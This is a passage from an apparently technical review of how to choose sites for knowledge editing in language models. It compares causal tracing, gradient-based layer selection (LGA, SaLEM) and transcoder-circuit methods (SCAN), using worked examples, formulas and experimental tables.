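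Suppose each layer had only two weights. At the first layer, the gradient for "Paris" is (1, 2) and the gradient for "Rome" is (2, 1), so their inner product is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4. At the second layer, the gradients are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and their inner product is 0. LGA chooses the first layer. A rule that used only the length of the "Rome" gradient would choose the second, because (0, 3) has length 3 and (2, 1) has length 2.24.

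The score is high when both gradients are long and point in similar directions, so the same weights affect both answers. Datta and colleagues argue that a strong gradient for the old answer marks a good place to unlearn it, and a strong gradient for the new answer marks a good place to learn it. It is harder to explain why the gradients should point the same way, because a small gradient step towards "Rome" then also makes "Paris" more likely. At the layer that scored 0, the same step would leave "Paris" roughly unchanged. The shared direction may reflect something both answers need, such as a tendency to complete the sentence with a city. LGA is therefore more plausible as a way to find weights that are involved in answering the question than as a guide to how to change them.

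The paper also gives a formal argument. By a first-order approximation, the smallest weight change that lowers the new answer's loss by $\delta$ has size $\delta/\lVert g'_L\rVert$. Datta and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\delta}{\lVert g'_L\rVert} \le \frac{\delta\, G}{\phi_L}$$

where $\phi_L$ is the layer's LGA score for one request and $G$ is the length of the longest old-answer gradient at any layer. A high score therefore guarantees that a fairly small change is enough, and a small change should disturb less of the model's other knowledge.

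This bound can be loose. In the example, $G$ is 3. The layer that scored 4 has an upper bound of 0.75$\delta$ but needs a change of only 0.45$\delta$. The layer that scored 0 has no finite upper bound, yet it needs only 0.33$\delta$. So LGA doesn't necessarily choose the layer that needs the smallest update. If that were the only aim, the gradient for the new answer would be enough, so adding the old answer's gradient has to be justified by experiments.

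Datta and colleagues tried leaving out the old answer's gradient on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies. On GPT-2 XL, the simplified selector gave the same editing scores as SaLEM, well below those of full LGA. On LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, its scores matched those of full LGA, presumably because it picked the same layers. The old answer's gradient therefore seems to have changed the choice of layers in only one of the three models.

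LGA chooses a layer using about 10% of a dataset, which is about 100 requests for zsRE and 30 for WikiBio, and excludes layers whose scores are extreme outliers. It then edits every fact in the rest of the dataset at that layer. On GPT-2 XL, this was roughly 30 to 60 times faster than making trial edits at every layer. The next section uses layer-by-layer tests to examine how well edits work at the chosen layers.

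### Transcoders: smaller units than a layer

LGA and causal tracing score whole layers, and each layer helps recall many facts. Knowledge neurons are smaller edit sites, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns. Changing its output to edit a fact about the Eiffel Tower could affect texts unrelated to Paris.

A transcoder is a separate network that researchers train to imitate one MLP layer using units that are easier to tell apart. Dunefsky and colleagues define it as

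$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The input $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP layer, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. A row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, the feature's encoder vector, determines which inputs activate it. The matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, its decoder vector, is what the feature adds to the output. Training minimises

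$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises any difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP layer's output. The second adds up the activations, so the loss is lower when most features are zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

A transcoder has the same structure as the key-value memory that Geva and colleagues described, with encoder vectors as keys and decoder vectors as values. However, it has far more key-value pairs and uses few at a time. The transcoders that Liu and colleagues used have 16,384 features per layer for Gemma2-2B and 163,840 for Qwen3-8B.

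Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small that responded most strongly to surname endings such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". In a blind test of 50 random features from one layer of Pythia-410M, they found a clear pattern in the activating inputs for 41 features and a possible pattern for eight more. Such patterns make features more useful for understanding a computation, but an interpretable feature need not be specific to a single fact. For example, a feature for Polish surnames would be a poor place to store one Polish person's birthplace.

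### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues train one transcoder for each MLP layer, and its features write only to that layer's output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder instead. Its features also read from one layer, but they have a separate decoder vector for every MLP layer from there onwards. The reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s output adds up the contributions of features from that layer and all earlier ones:

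$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$. If several successive layers all strengthen the idea of Paris, a set of per-layer transcoders may need a near-copy of the same feature at each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can represent them all with one feature, which gives a shorter and simpler circuit. The price is many more decoder weights. With the same number of features, a cross-layer transcoder has about $n/2$ times as many for a model with $n$ layers.

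Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications of this work in their introduction to a joint review of circuit research by several AI groups. In the review's tests, cross-layer transcoders generally gave better results than per-layer ones, though per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. Per-layer transcoders, which SCAN uses, have an advantage for choosing an edit site that such tests don't measure, because each feature corresponds to one layer and selecting the feature also selects where to edit. A cross-layer feature may write to twenty layers, so someone still has to decide which of those contributions to change.

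### Drawing the graph for one prompt

An attribution graph shows how the active features lead to the answer on a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the possible answers, and error nodes. An error node is the difference between the real MLP layer's output at a token and the transcoder's. Including these differences makes the graph's activations and output match the real model's on that prompt.

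Error nodes have no incoming edges, because the transcoder doesn't account for where they come from, and they contain no features that an editor could select. If half of the influence on "Paris" came from error nodes, even the best choice of features would miss that half. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

To compute the edges, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had on the prompt. The input to each feature is then a linear function of the earlier features' activations, and the edge from feature $u$ to a later feature $v$ is

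$$A_{u\to v} = z_u\,\frac{\partial h_v}{\partial z_u}$$

where $z_u$ is the activation of $u$ and $h_v$ is the input to $v$ before its activation function. This is again an activation times a gradient. If both features are at the same token and $u$ reaches $v$ directly through the residual stream, the gradient is simply the dot product of $u$'s decoder vector and $v$'s encoder vector. For example, if $u$ has an activation of 2 and the dot product is 0.25, the edge is 0.5. For features at different tokens, the gradient also accounts for what attention copies from one token to the other.

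The frozen model is linear between features, so these edges are exact for it, whereas activation times gradient is normally only an approximation. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source implementation, which runs one backward pass from each target to compute the edges from all earlier nodes.

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information attention moved, but not why the model attended to one token and ignored another. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model has to complete the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had very little influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acted mainly by changing attention patterns. Similarly, a feature that directs attention to "Eiffel Tower" could be essential for recalling "Paris" and still get a low score. *Tracing Attention Computation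 Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns as well.

### Adding up the paths

A feature can affect the answer directly and through other features. Suppose a small invented graph has features $u$, $v$ and $w$, and these edges:

- $u$ to $v$: 0.5
- $v$ to "Paris": 0.6
- $u$ to "Paris": 0.1
- $w$ to "Paris": 0.2

Ranking by direct edges alone would put $u$ last. But $u$ also acts through $v$, and multiplying the edges along that path gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The total for $u$ is therefore 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, more than $w$'s 0.2.

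For a large graph, it is easier to do this with a matrix $A$ that has a row for each target and a column for each source. $A$ contains the direct effects, $A^2$ contains the sums over all two-step paths, $A^3$ covers three-step paths, and so on. The sum over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Liu and colleagues state this result for matrices with a norm below 1, which ensures that the series converges. An attribution graph doesn't need that condition. Its edges only run forwards, so no path is longer than the number of nodes, and the series stops by itself. With the nodes in the order $u$, $v$, $w$, "Paris", the example gives

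$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0.5&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0.1&0.6&0.2&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0.5&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0.4&0.6&0.2&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row of $B$ holds the total influence of each feature on "Paris". The three totals sum to 1.2, and $v$ and $u$ account for 1.0 of that, or five sixths. A pruning rule that keeps the strongest features until they cover five sixths of the influence would keep these two and remove $w$.

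SCAN, as Liu and colleagues describe it, sums the raw edges in this way. Ameisen and colleagues first take absolute values and divide each edge by the total of all edges into the same target. Since $u$ is the only input to $v$, the edge between them becomes 1. The edges into "Paris" become 0.67 from $v$, 0.11 from $u$ and 0.22 from $w$. The totals are then 0.78 for $u$, 0.67 for $v$ and 0.22 for $w$, so an editor limited to one feature would change $u$ instead of $v$, the top feature when raw edges are summed.

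Normalising seems the better choice here. In this graph $v$ is active only because of $u$, so switching off $u$ would remove both its own 0.1 and the 0.6 that comes from $v$. The contribution of $u$ is therefore 0.7, but the raw sum gives 0.4. The edge from $v$ to "Paris" already includes $v$'s activation, so the raw product is correct only if that activation is 1.

Summing over paths appears to help. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each active feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's normalised total influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the answer did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

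### Where the circuit ends

Even with sparse features, the graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues first keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold. The resulting graph is the transcoder circuit, which often still has hundreds of nodes.

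They describe the thresholds as arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the graphs readable. A feature that makes a graph harder to read may still need to change for an edit to work on paraphrases, so the best threshold for editing has to be found by experiment. Liu and colleagues use the same 80% and 98% for Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B, and 90% and 99% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

### SCAN's last filter

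SCAN builds its graph from the edit prompt and the old answer. To edit the Eiffel Tower's location, it would trace the features that lead to "Paris", add up their influence over all paths and prune the graph. It then keeps only the features, from any layer, that are active at the last subject token. The listed settings are 200 features for Gemma2-2B, 300 for Qwen3-8B and 450 for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Gemma2-2B's transcoders have about 426,000 features, so 200 is about 0.05% of them.

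The last step removes a large part of the circuit. In 1,000 CounterFact cases, about half of the selected nodes were at the final token of the prompt, and over 75% were at either that token or the last subject token. The nodes at the last subject token were mostly in shallow layers, and those at the final token were mostly in middle to deep layers.

Liu and colleagues give an example of why they don't edit the whole circuit. The prompts "The mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes is" and "Arend Lijphart is a native speaker of" both have the answer "Dutch". Their circuits share two features, at layers 19 and 24, that promote the names of many languages. Editing these features to change the model's answer for Stieltjes could easily change its answer for Lijphart too.

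They tested several filters by comparing the features selected for an edit prompt with those selected for a paraphrase and for a neighbouring fact. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of features that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. A good filter should give high similarity with the paraphrase and low similarity with the neighbour.

| Features kept | Qwen3-8B: paraphrase | Qwen3-8B: neighbour | Gemma2-2B: paraphrase | Gemma2-2B: neighbour |
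|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole circuit | 0.258 | 0.297 | 0.251 | 0.300 |
| Active at last subject token | 0.594 | 0.162 | 0.509 | 0.153 |
| Not active at final token | 0.346 | 0.151 | 0.312 | 0.160 |
| Both conditions | 0.574 | 0.094 | 0.491 | 0.118 |

Without a filter, the circuit for an edit prompt was slightly more similar to a neighbouring fact's circuit than to a paraphrase's. This is a serious problem for the idea that a transcoder circuit alone isolates a fact. Keeping only the features active at the last subject token made the paraphrase's circuit the more similar one in both models. Liu and colleagues favour this filter, although requiring both conditions gave a slightly larger gap between paraphrases and neighbours.

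The improvement may come from features that only recognise the subject's name. In CounterFact, paraphrases keep that name and neighbouring facts don't, so features that respond to "Eiffel Tower" would pass this test even if they had nothing to do with the tower's location. A relation-specificity question, such as when the tower opened, would be a harder test.

This is a practical concern because these models process tokens from left to right. The activations at the last subject token are therefore identical in "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower opened in the year". Any difference between the two selections there must come from the attribution step, which works backwards from "Paris" in one case and "1889" in the other. ROME already edits at the last subject token, so transcoders don't give SCAN a new position to edit, but the circuit can help choose among the features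 active there.

### What the selectors have in common, and where they differ

The outputs of these methods range from a layer for a whole dataset to a few hundred features for one fact.

| Method | What it scores | Answer used | Basis for one choice | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Internal states, or windows of MLP outputs | Old | Average over many facts | A layer or range of layers, at the last subject token |
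| Knowledge neurons | MLP neurons | Old | One fact | A few neurons |
| SaLEM | Weights of each layer | New | Sample of edit requests | One layer |
| LGA | Weights of each MLP layer | Old and new | Sample of edit requests | One layer |
| SCAN | Transcoder features and the paths between them | Old | One edit prompt | A set of features from several layers |

Gradient methods and transcoder circuits overlap, because every edge in an attribution graph is a gradient multiplied by an activation. LGA and SCAN differ in the units they use and in how they treat paths. LGA takes gradients with respect to the model's weights and sums them by layer, while SCAN takes them with respect to features and follows the paths between those features.

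An experiment could separate these two differences. Ameisen and colleagues note that the same kind of graph can use ordinary MLP neurons in place of transcoder features, so an experimenter could build both graphs for the same fact and edit the top-ranked units in each. If the feature edits leaked less to the Louvre than the neuron edits, the improvement would come from the transcoder. If neurons did equally well, the benefit would come from following the paths, and training a transcoder would be unnecessary.

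The number of facts behind each choice also matters. If every fact had its own best site, the fixed layer from LGA or causal tracing would be wrong for many facts, and a method that selects a site for each fact would have an advantage. But an attribution graph describes a single run of the model, so a site chosen from one graph is more likely to depend on the prompt's wording. Lindsey and colleagues say that such graphs can show the steps behind one recalled fact but don't directly show how the model stores facts in general. Building graphs for several paraphrases and keeping the features they share might help an edit hold across wordings.

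### Turning a feature into an edit

An editor can change the weights of a selected layer directly because the layer is part of the model. A transcoder feature belongs to a separate network that approximates the MLP layer, and the model runs without that network. The feature's decoder vector is generally not a row or column of the model's own matrices, and changing it has no effect on the model until a further step transfers the change.

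One option is to change the feature's activation while the model runs. In Hanna and colleagues' library, a user specifies a layer, a token position, a feature and a new activation value. Raising the activation from 2.0 to 5.0, for example, adds three times the feature's decoder vector to the residual stream. This works well for testing whether a feature matters, but the decoder vector is fixed, so changing activations may not produce the new answer if no available feature promotes "Rome".

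SCAN changes the decoder vectors instead. It trains new ones, $\hat{f}_u$, that make the new answer likely, and adds the difference from the old ones, $f_u$, to the model's activations:

$$\Delta = \sum_u z_u\,(\hat{f}_u - f_u)$$

This can produce directions that no original feature had. It is still an activation edit, and it needs the transcoder, the saved vectors and a rule for when to apply them.

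Someone could also replace the MLP layers with transcoders permanently and edit the transcoders' weights. This would make the edit part of the model, along with the transcoders' errors. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of prompts. An error correction recorded on one prompt doesn't solve this, because it applies only to that prompt.

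To change the original weights, one could combine SCAN's correction with ROME's formula. At a given layer, the target value would be

$$v_* = Wk_* + \Delta$$

where $k_*$ is the subject's key and $\Delta$ includes only the selected features from that layer. ROME's rank-one update would then write the correction into $W$. The result would no longer depend on the transcoder, but it would lose some of the feature's selectivity. The feature responds only when the MLP layer's input matches its encoder vector, while ROME's update leaks to any subject whose key overlaps with $k_*$, even if the original feature is silent for that subject.

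The simplest way to turn a transcoder circuit into an edit site is to add up the influence of the selected features at each layer, choose the layer with the highest total and run ordinary ROME there. This discards most of the circuit's detail, so it would test only whether transcoder circuits pick better layers, not better features. But it would allow a comparison with layers chosen by causal tracing or LGA under the same update rule.

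## Tests that edit layer by layer with the method held fixed

If causal tracing finds good edit sites, a fact should be easiest to change at the layers where its tracing score is high. Hase and colleagues tested this by using ROME to edit each fact separately at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28). They used the same update rule throughout, so they could compare the layers directly.

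They started from about 10% of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, since tracing needs a correct answer to recover. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded the largest effect at any token. They divided this effect by the probability that the noise had removed, so a score of 1 means the correct answer's probability recovered completely.

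The scores peaked at different layers for different facts. Many peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that MEMIT edits in GPT-J (layers 4 to 9 when counted from 1, as Hase and colleagues do). Yet ROME edits at layer 6 had an average rewrite score of 99%, so they must have worked on most of these facts too.

### Tracing scores and edit success

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing score and its rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger signs of storage at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers.

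Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions that predict an edit's score from the choice of layer, from the tracing score, or from both. The table gives the share of variance each regression explained for ROME.

| Score | Layer only | Tracing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Paraphrase | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Neighbourhood | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Average of the three | 62.0% | 0.3% | 62.9% |

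Once the layer is known, the tracing score explains only 0.1 percentage points more of the variance in rewrite success. This result started the dispute over whether locating a fact helps with editing it.

The 94.7% figure overstates how much the choice of layer matters. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except layer 28, the last one. If eight of the nine layers always scored 1 and the ninth always scored 0, the standard deviation of the scores would be 0.31. The regression errors in the paper imply that the actual value is about 0.32, so nearly all the variance probably comes from failed edits at layer 28. Any selector that avoids the last layer would do well on this measure.

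Tracing added more for paraphrases, where it raised the share of variance explained by a small but statistically significant 2.4 points. That share doesn't show whether higher tracing scores went with better or worse edits. For the average of the three scores, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers, so some of the 2.4 points may come from facts that were harder to edit where tracing scored them highly.

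Neither the layer nor the tracing score predicted much about neighbouring facts, leaving 98.5% of the variation unexplained. Some edits may leak to neighbours whichever layer is edited, while others may leak only at certain layers. Choosing a layer for each fact could help only in the second case. The regressions can't separate the two cases because they have no term for the individual fact.

### How far the result holds

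The result also holds for editing methods other than ROME. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with MEMIT spread over five layers and with constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. Tracing never added more than 0.2 points for rewrite success. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with zsRE, and with a different localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. Using only the tracing effect at the last subject token, where ROME makes its edit, didn't help either.

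They also considered whether most facts are spread over so many layers that every edit hits part of the fact. To check, they picked out 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, but tracing still added only 0.2 points for these facts.

One weakness is that they tuned each method's settings at layer 6 of GPT-J and reused them at the other layers, some of which might have scored higher with their own settings. This could distort a comparison between layers, but it is less likely to explain the lack of correlation across facts edited at the same layer.

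### Making the edit resemble the tracing

Causal tracing recovers the old answer from a corrupted prompt, while an ordinary edit produces a new answer to a clean one. Hase and colleagues wondered whether this mismatch explained their result, so they devised four other editing problems. For the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain, the aims are as follows:

- Tracing Reversal: make the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the university's name.
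- Fact Erasure: make "Spain" less likely.
- Fact Amplification: make "Spain" even more likely.
- Fact Forcing: add noise to the university's name and make the model answer "Spain" anyway.

Fact Erasure is perhaps the fairest test of the idea that tracing finds stored facts, because removing a fact should be easiest where the model stores it. Tracing added at most 0.3 points for Fact Erasure, compared with up to 1.1 for Fact Amplification and up to 1.5 for Tracing Reversal.

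Fact Forcing, which edits a model to answer correctly when noise hides the subject's name, was a partial exception. Tracing raised the explained variance in rewrite success from 63.4% to 66.6% when five layers were fine-tuned, and from 69.7% to 72.4% when one layer was. The results for the other problems suggest that neither the target answer nor the direction of the change was responsible, so Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisy input. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing scores, and this kind of edit has no practical use.

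They explain the main result by suggesting that an edit at one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this is puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters. They still credit tracing with identifying the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Their negative result concerns the choice among MLP layers and leaves open whether other kinds of localization help.

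### Later tests of causal tracing

There are signs that tracing scores for single facts are unstable, which would weaken any correlation with edit success. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" pointed to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" to layer 20. These are a few hand-picked cases that demonstrate a software tool, but if they are typical, choosing a layer for each fact from a single tracing prompt would be partly arbitrary. A more stable measure of storage might then predict edit success better than the one Hase and colleagues used.

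Averaging over many facts should reduce this problem. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared average tracing scores with the results of edits. They mainly studied LLaDA and Dream, which are masked diffusion models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of always writing from left to right. They applied MEMIT to four neighbouring layers at a time, moving up the model one layer per trial.

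In LLaDA, the causal tracing scores and the edit success rates ranked the layers almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing scores had already fallen. A gradient score, the MLP output multiplied by its gradient, agreed closely with tracing in both models (0.90 and 0.98), so in Dream it would have been about as poor a guide to editing as tracing was.

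The LLaDA result is compatible with the near-zero correlations in GPT-J, because average scores can point to a good region of a model even if the score for one fact doesn't predict where that fact is best edited. The Dream result led Park and Jo to choose their layers by testing edits directly. The best windows were layers 1 to 4 in LLaMA-3-8B and layers 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B, two ordinary left-to-right models.

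Tracing can also point to the wrong token. In DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model, tracing effects were strongest at the first subject token, but edits there succeeded for 62% of facts, compared with 91% at the last subject token.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether a successful edit shows that the chosen site was special. They searched for the best edit at each site and found a case in which edits at random sites worked as well as aligning the full model. Their edits come from alignment training, so the result may not carry over to ROME, but it is a good reason to want controls. A successful edit at a transcoder-selected site is weak evidence that the transcoder picked a better site until someone compares it with equally well-optimised edits at other sites.

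Practice has changed only partly. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, still uses causal tracing on each model and edits the six consecutive layers with the largest total effect. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which uses transcoders to study edited models, lists as a limitation that causal tracing fails to find the best layer.

### One fixed layer, or the best layer for each fact

A perfect selector might choose a different layer for each fact. To measure how much this could improve editing, Datta and colleagues edited each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They used R-ROME, a more stable variant of ROME, and scored rewrite accuracy as the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicted correctly.

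They then compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing every fact at the "golden layer", the single layer with the best average over the whole dataset. The table gives rewrite accuracy at the golden layer as a percentage and, in brackets, the further gain from using each fact's best layer.

| Model | zsRE | WikiBio | WikiRecent | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.93 (+0.07) | 82.56 (+6.41) | 98.87 (+0.87) | 98.71 (+1.29) |
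| LLaMA2-7B | 96.67 (+0.24) | 99.12 (+0.88) | 97.92 (+1.05) | 99.95 (+0.05) |
| Gemma3-12B | 97.63 (+2.34) | 85.38 (+7.58) | 97.89 (+2.02) | 100.00 (+0.00) |

On a fifth dataset, WikiCounterfact, the golden layers scored between 94% and 99%, and the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-2 XL.

The figures in brackets are upper limits, because Datta and colleagues picked the best layer for each fact after seeing the results, which no real selector can do. With this update rule, a method that used causal tracing, gradients or transcoder circuits to pick one layer per fact could not beat the golden layer by more than these amounts. Except on WikiBio, where the new answers can be long statements, rewrite accuracy could improve very little.

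A poor guess at the golden layer often lowers the score only slightly. For Gemma3-12B on CounterFact, selecting on a 10% sample of the data gave layer 8, while the best layer on the remaining facts was layer 35. The two layers scored 99.41% and 100%. Layers chosen on one dataset also worked well on others, with an average loss of about 1.8 points in rewrite accuracy.

These results set no upper limit on how much choosing a layer for each fact could help with paraphrases or neighbouring facts, because Datta and colleagues chose each fact's best layer by rewrite accuracy alone. Suppose two facts can both be rewritten perfectly at layers 10 and 20, but the first edit carries over to paraphrases only at layer 10 and the second only at layer 20. Editing both facts at the same one of these layers would succeed on half the paraphrases, and choosing the better layer for each fact would succeed on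 all of them, but rewrite accuracy would be the same either way.

On CounterFact, the best fixed layer reached a paraphrase accuracy of 80.3% in GPT-2 XL, 82.0% in LLaMA2-7B and 93.5% in Gemma3-12B, which leaves room for improvement. It is unknown how much higher accuracy could go if the layer were chosen separately for each fact.

### The best layer depends on the measure

Datta and colleagues also report the best fixed layer for each measure. They count layers from 0, so layer 47 is the last layer of GPT-2 XL.

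| Model and dataset | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 19 | 17 | 47 | 29 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 18 | 18 | 47 | 15 |
| LLaMA2-7B, zsRE | 10 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| LLaMA2-7B, CounterFact | 4 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemma3-12B, zsRE | 18 | 40 | 11 | 22 |
| Gemma3-12B, CounterFact | 35 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these differences may be noise between nearly equal layers, but the locality results for GPT-2 XL probably reflect weak edits. An edit that changes almost nothing leaves other facts alone, and edits at the last layer of GPT-J mostly failed. Park and Jo also found that the windows with the highest specificity tended to be those where the edit was too weak, so they left specificity out of their selection rule.

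Paraphrase success can also vary much more between layers than rewrite success. Park and Jo edited 100 facts in DiffuLLaMA, another diffusion model. Moving the edits from layers 2–5 to layers 8–11 lowered rewrite success from 96% to 86% and paraphrase success from 67% to 42%. Measuring only rewrite success would miss most of the difference between these edit sites.

Hase and colleagues also tested how well edits preserve the model's knowledge of the edited subject. They had the unedited GPT-J continue prompts such as "Eiffel Tower is a", then measured how much less likely those continuations became after the edit. Editing later layers generally did better on this test, while editing earlier layers tended to do better on the other scores. Including this test in the average moved the best layers slightly towards the middle of the model.

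### Layers chosen by gradient, by tracing and by chance

Datta and colleagues compared their gradient method, LGA, with causal tracing and with the average of three randomly chosen layers. These are the results on zsRE with R-ROME:

| Model | Selector | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Causal tracing | 0.967 | 0.747 | 0.961 | 0.484 |
| GPT-2 XL | Random | 0.854 | 0.592 | 0.970 | 0.478 |
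| GPT-2 XL | LGA | 0.985 | 0.815 | 0.954 | 0.476 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Causal tracing | 0.959 | 0.886 | 0.992 | 0.583 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Random | 0.958 | 0.812 | 0.989 | 0.565 |
| LLaMA2-7B | LGA | 0.963 | 0.899 | 0.993 | 0.595 |
| Gemma3-12B | Causal tracing | 0.858 | 0.704 | 0.942 | 0.499 |
| Gemma3-12B | Random | 0.820 | 0.769 | 0.799 | 0.447 |
| Gemma3-12B | LGA | 0.954 | 0.880 | 0.774 | 0.520 |

LGA's clearest advantage is on paraphrases. In GPT-2 XL, edits at the layer it chose scored 0.815, compared with 0.747 for causal tracing's layer and an average of 0.592 for random layers. The update rule was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the choice of layer affects paraphrase success. However, the random average covers only three layers, so a single very early or very late one could have lowered it considerably.

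On Gemma3-12B, LGA scored 17.6 points higher than causal tracing on paraphrases but 16.9 points lower on locality. Even on zsRE's unrelated locality questions, the edited model changed its prediction for 23% of answer tokens. Someone who wanted to change where the model places the Eiffel Tower without affecting its other answers might well prefer the layer that causal tracing chose.

Portability, measured here with questions that need one further step of reasoning, hardly differed between selectors in GPT-2 XL. LGA scored 0.476, random layers 0.478 and causal tracing 0.484. A better selector wouldn't have helped much, because the best fixed layer also scored only 0.484. The selectors differed more in Gemma3-12B, where LGA scored 0.520 and random layers 0.447, but the best fixed layer still reached only 0.548. With this update rule, moving the edit to another layer doesn't make it carry over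 reliably to entailed facts.

Causal tracing scored higher overall than random layers in all three models, despite its poor record on individual facts. As in LLaDA, its average over many facts seems to have been a useful rough guide.

### How large the gradient advantage is

Datta and colleagues also tested ROME and EMMET, a batch version of ROME, on GPT-2 XL. Across three update rules and four datasets, LGA's overall score was on average 1.94% higher than causal tracing's, in relative terms. The exception was EMMET on WikiBio, where LGA scored 0.671 and causal tracing 0.692. LGA's layer was slightly better for rewriting there, but its locality was 0.279, compared with 0.389 for causal tracing's.

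The average gain over SaLEM, the other gradient method, was much larger at 29.4%. On zsRE, SaLEM's layer had a rewrite accuracy of only 0.691, which is worse than random, so using gradients does not guarantee a good layer.

The order changed on WikiRecent, which those averages leave out. SaLEM had the best overall score in GPT-2 XL under all three update rules, and causal tracing beat LGA in LLaMA2-7B, 0.7456 to 0.7445. The paper's text still describes LGA as significantly better than causal tracing on this dataset. LGA won in Gemma3-12B, but by less than half a point.

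The results for ten sequential edits are also mixed. On zsRE, LGA's layer gave a rewrite accuracy of 0.827 in GPT-2 XL, against 0.508 for causal tracing's layer, but in Gemma3-12B causal tracing's layer did better, with 0.650 against 0.489. With only ten facts in each test, differences of this size could easily be due to the facts chosen.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared choosing layers separately for each input with using layers fixed by causal tracing, in an editor for Gemma3 that handles images as well as text. It describes choosing layers for each input as substantially more effective, but the results are mixed. Reliability rose from 95.2 to 96.0 and a second measure of generality from 75.0 to 76.3, while the ordinary generality score fell from 93.3 to 91.1 and locality from 96.8 to 95.9. These small differences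 are weak evidence against using fixed layers.

### Sites smaller than a layer

All these tests treat an MLP layer, or a block of layers, as the smallest possible edit site. Moving an R-ROME edit from layer 17 to layer 18 changes which hidden units it uses, but it still uses all the units in the layer, including any that respond equally to the Louvre.

Datta and colleagues tried 48 single-layer edits for each fact in GPT-2 XL, so their upper limits don't apply to an edit that changes only a few transcoder features, or features from several layers together. Such an edit might alter the model's answers about the Louvre less than an edit of any whole layer, or it might carry over less well to paraphrases. Rewrite accuracy is already close to 100% at many layers, so any advantage of a smaller site would have to appear in the other scores.

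## Sites chosen by mechanism compared with sites chosen by effect on the output

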